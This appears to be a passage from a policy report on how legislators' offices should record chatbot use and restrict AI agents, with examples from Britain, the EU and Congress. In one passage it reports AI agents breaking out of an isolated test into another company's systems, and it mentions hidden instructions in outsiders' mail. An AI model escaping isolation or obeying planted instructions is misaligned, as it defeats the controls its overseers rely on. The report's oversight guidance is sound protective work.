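Stegmüller notes in *EPGenAI Hub* that the EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI-written texts about matters of public interest since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newsletter may therefore need a label if no one reviewed it, and an office would need a record to show that the review took place.

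### What the records should show

In January 2025, somebody asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused in its *Response* (2025) because Kyle had used one account for both personal and official questions, and separating them would have cost more than £600, the limit for such requests. It offered instead to extract a plain text copy of the official questions, which it released in March in a second *Response* (2025).

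The release contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" means. He also asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. ChatGPT gave ten reasons for the slow adoption of AI, including a lack of government support. The release doesn't show whether Kyle checked any of these reasons, passed them to officials or changed a policy because of them. It also has no dates and doesn't identify the model.

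Kyle's questions look like ordinary background research, but a list of questions and answers can't show whether a politician used a chatbot for advice or let it decide. For anything important, a record should also show the date, the tool, the documents it received, what a person changed, who made the decision and why. Most of this can be recorded automatically, but the person who decided has to write down the reason.

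According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, earlier requests for ministers' search histories failed because a search doesn't produce new information. That distinction between searches and chatbots will be hard to maintain now that search engines put AI-written answers above their links.

Britain's freedom of information law covered Kyle's chats because he was a minister. It doesn't cover individual MPs, and the American one doesn't cover Congress. In October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about reports that he had spent hours consulting the chatbot Grok. They argued that his questions and its answers are presidential records, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They also argued that the public has a right to know when officials rely on a chatbot. That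 argument would apply to their own chats, although the law they cited doesn't.

The US National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI inputs and results if they rely on them in a decision, use them for official business or build them into an agency system. Agencies judge for themselves whether a chat meets these criteria, so some cases are unclear. A legislator's office could use a simpler rule and keep any chat it used in a letter, briefing, bill or speech, or in deciding a vote. It could delete the rest after a few weeks. Politicians should be able to ask basic questions, such as what antimatter is, without worrying about news coverage, because otherwise some would stop asking.

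Constituents' privacy is a stronger reason to limit records. A full log of casework would contain diagnoses, debts and immigration histories. Keeping it for years to hold the member accountable would expose people who wrote to her in confidence. But if the office deletes everything after a month, a constituent who lost a benefit because of an incorrect letter can't prove what happened.

An office can solve most of this problem by keeping two records. The first is a general log without personal details, which might have this entry: "3 July. Chatbot drafted an enquiry to the benefits department from dates only. Caseworker deleted one unsupported claim and sent it." The office can keep this log for the member's whole term and show it to an auditor. The second is the full exchange, which should stay in the constituent's case file, under the same access limits, at least until the deadline for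 an appeal or complaint has passed. In Britain and the EU, constituents can hold the office to account without making their affairs public, because they can generally ask for the personal data it holds on them. That data should include what staff typed about them into a chatbot.

Official work also needs its own account. If Kyle had kept one, his department couldn't have refused the first request on the ground that it had to separate official chats from personal ones.

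### Why agents need tighter permissions

Staff can approve a chatbot's letter only while it is still a draft. If an agent sends the letter first and then asks them to confirm it, they can apologise for the letter but can't stop it. This fails the first question in the test for delegation, because nobody could have decided otherwise.

The Senate has so far kept AI agents out. Under its rules, AI platforms "cannot independently access" Senate drives, shared folders or email, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, thinks security is often a pretext for being slow, and points out that large companies use these tools with plenty of sensitive customer data. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, considers the risk of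 leaks significant, but adds that the sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, has an incentive to refuse most things to avoid blame if something goes wrong.

Kovacevich's comparison has limits, because a company can weigh expected losses against profits and compensate its customers, who can also go elsewhere. A constituent whose immigration file leaks may be in danger, and she usually has only one representative to ask for help. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated.

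An office can still get some of the benefit safely by separating what an agent may read from what it may do. Senator Bernie Moreno told an interviewer that his office has an AI "staffer" called Albert and that it is great for research. His office didn't tell NPR how Albert works or whether it complies with Senate rules. An agent that searches only public sources and saves its findings in a folder could do much of that research without access to anybody's mail.

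An agent that does more than research should have its own account instead of using the member's, so that the log shows which actions it took and staff can shut it off without locking her out. It may save drafts, set reminders and move cases up the queue, since staff can easily reverse these. A named person should have to approve before it sends or deletes anything or closes a case. The software has to enforce this, because the model may fail to follow an instruction to "always ask first".

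The person should approve the exact text and recipient. Approving a plan, such as "write to the benefits department about this case", doesn't cover the wording of the letter. If the agent changes a word afterwards, it needs new approval. These limits matter most for an agent that reads mail from outsiders, because that mail may contain hidden instructions.

Long tasks need more than one approval. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99^20), assuming the errors are independent. Staff who see only its final report may not notice if it picked the wrong agency at step four.

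### Sampling and stopping

Nobody reads the work that the chatbot completes alone, so the office manager has to sample it. If she checks 20 items in a month and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 checks without a mistake, it is probably below 3%. She has to start counting again if the supplier changes the model. The letters that people check need sampling too, preferably with some planted errors. Spot checks like Slotkin's can show that somebody has uploaded a constituent's name, even if the resulting letter was perfect.

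The office should decide in advance when it will stop using a tool, because it will be reluctant to do so once it depends on it. These events should stop it at once:

- The tool sends, deletes or changes something without the required approval.
- It reveals a constituent's details to somebody else.
- The supplier changes the model and nobody has repeated the office's tests.
- Nobody with the time to check its drafts is available.

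Mistakes in letters call for a different rule. Caseworkers get deadlines wrong too, and if an office withdrew its chatbot after every error, staff would soon stop reporting errors. It's better to count the serious mistakes in a sample of letters from before the office had the chatbot, and stop using it if its letters have serious mistakes more often. After even one wrong deadline, staff should search the log for other people who got the same advice and write to them.

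The IPU's advice to name someone who can withdraw a system works for a parliament. In a small office, that person may be the chief of staff who bought the chatbot and doesn't want to admit that it failed. So anyone on staff should be able to stop the chatbot, but only the chief of staff should be able to restart it, after writing down what went wrong. The office must also be able to work without the chatbot, which means keeping its phone lists and standard letters up to date.

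### What the rules cost

This procedure can take as much time as the chatbot saves, especially on simple letters. For those, a standard reply that the member has approved once may be better than a new draft for each person.

Strict rules may also lead staff to use private accounts, where the office can't see what they do. One press secretary with a strict policy told the Post she had caught her assistant breaking it. Slow approval makes private accounts more tempting. Wilson told Congress that the House often takes more than a year to approve a new tool and sometimes never answers, while a staffer can open a private account in a minute. She wants a faster route for low-risk tools and full reviews for those that need sensitive data.

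These are only a few stories, and nobody has measured how much private use a ban causes. Private use also happens without strict rules. One Republican aide, unsure what the rules allowed, gave his personal Claude account years of text messages and contacts. A clear rule and an approved tool might have stopped him.

When an office's rules are loose, the member has to answer for work that nobody read. This happened to Anna Paulina Luna when her office filed a summary that still contained a chatbot's label. The template makes staff responsible for what they approve, which is fair only if they have time to read it.

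Careful offices may also fall behind careless ones. The press secretary with the strict policy thought this unfair, and said her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with AI. A minimum standard for the whole chamber would reduce that pressure, but only if somebody enforced it.

Slotkin wrote her policy with her staff because she expects them to find new uses for AI whatever she decides. An office could also ask staff which private AI accounts they already use and for what, and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. It could then approve a tool for that work or explain why the work has to stay off limits to AI.
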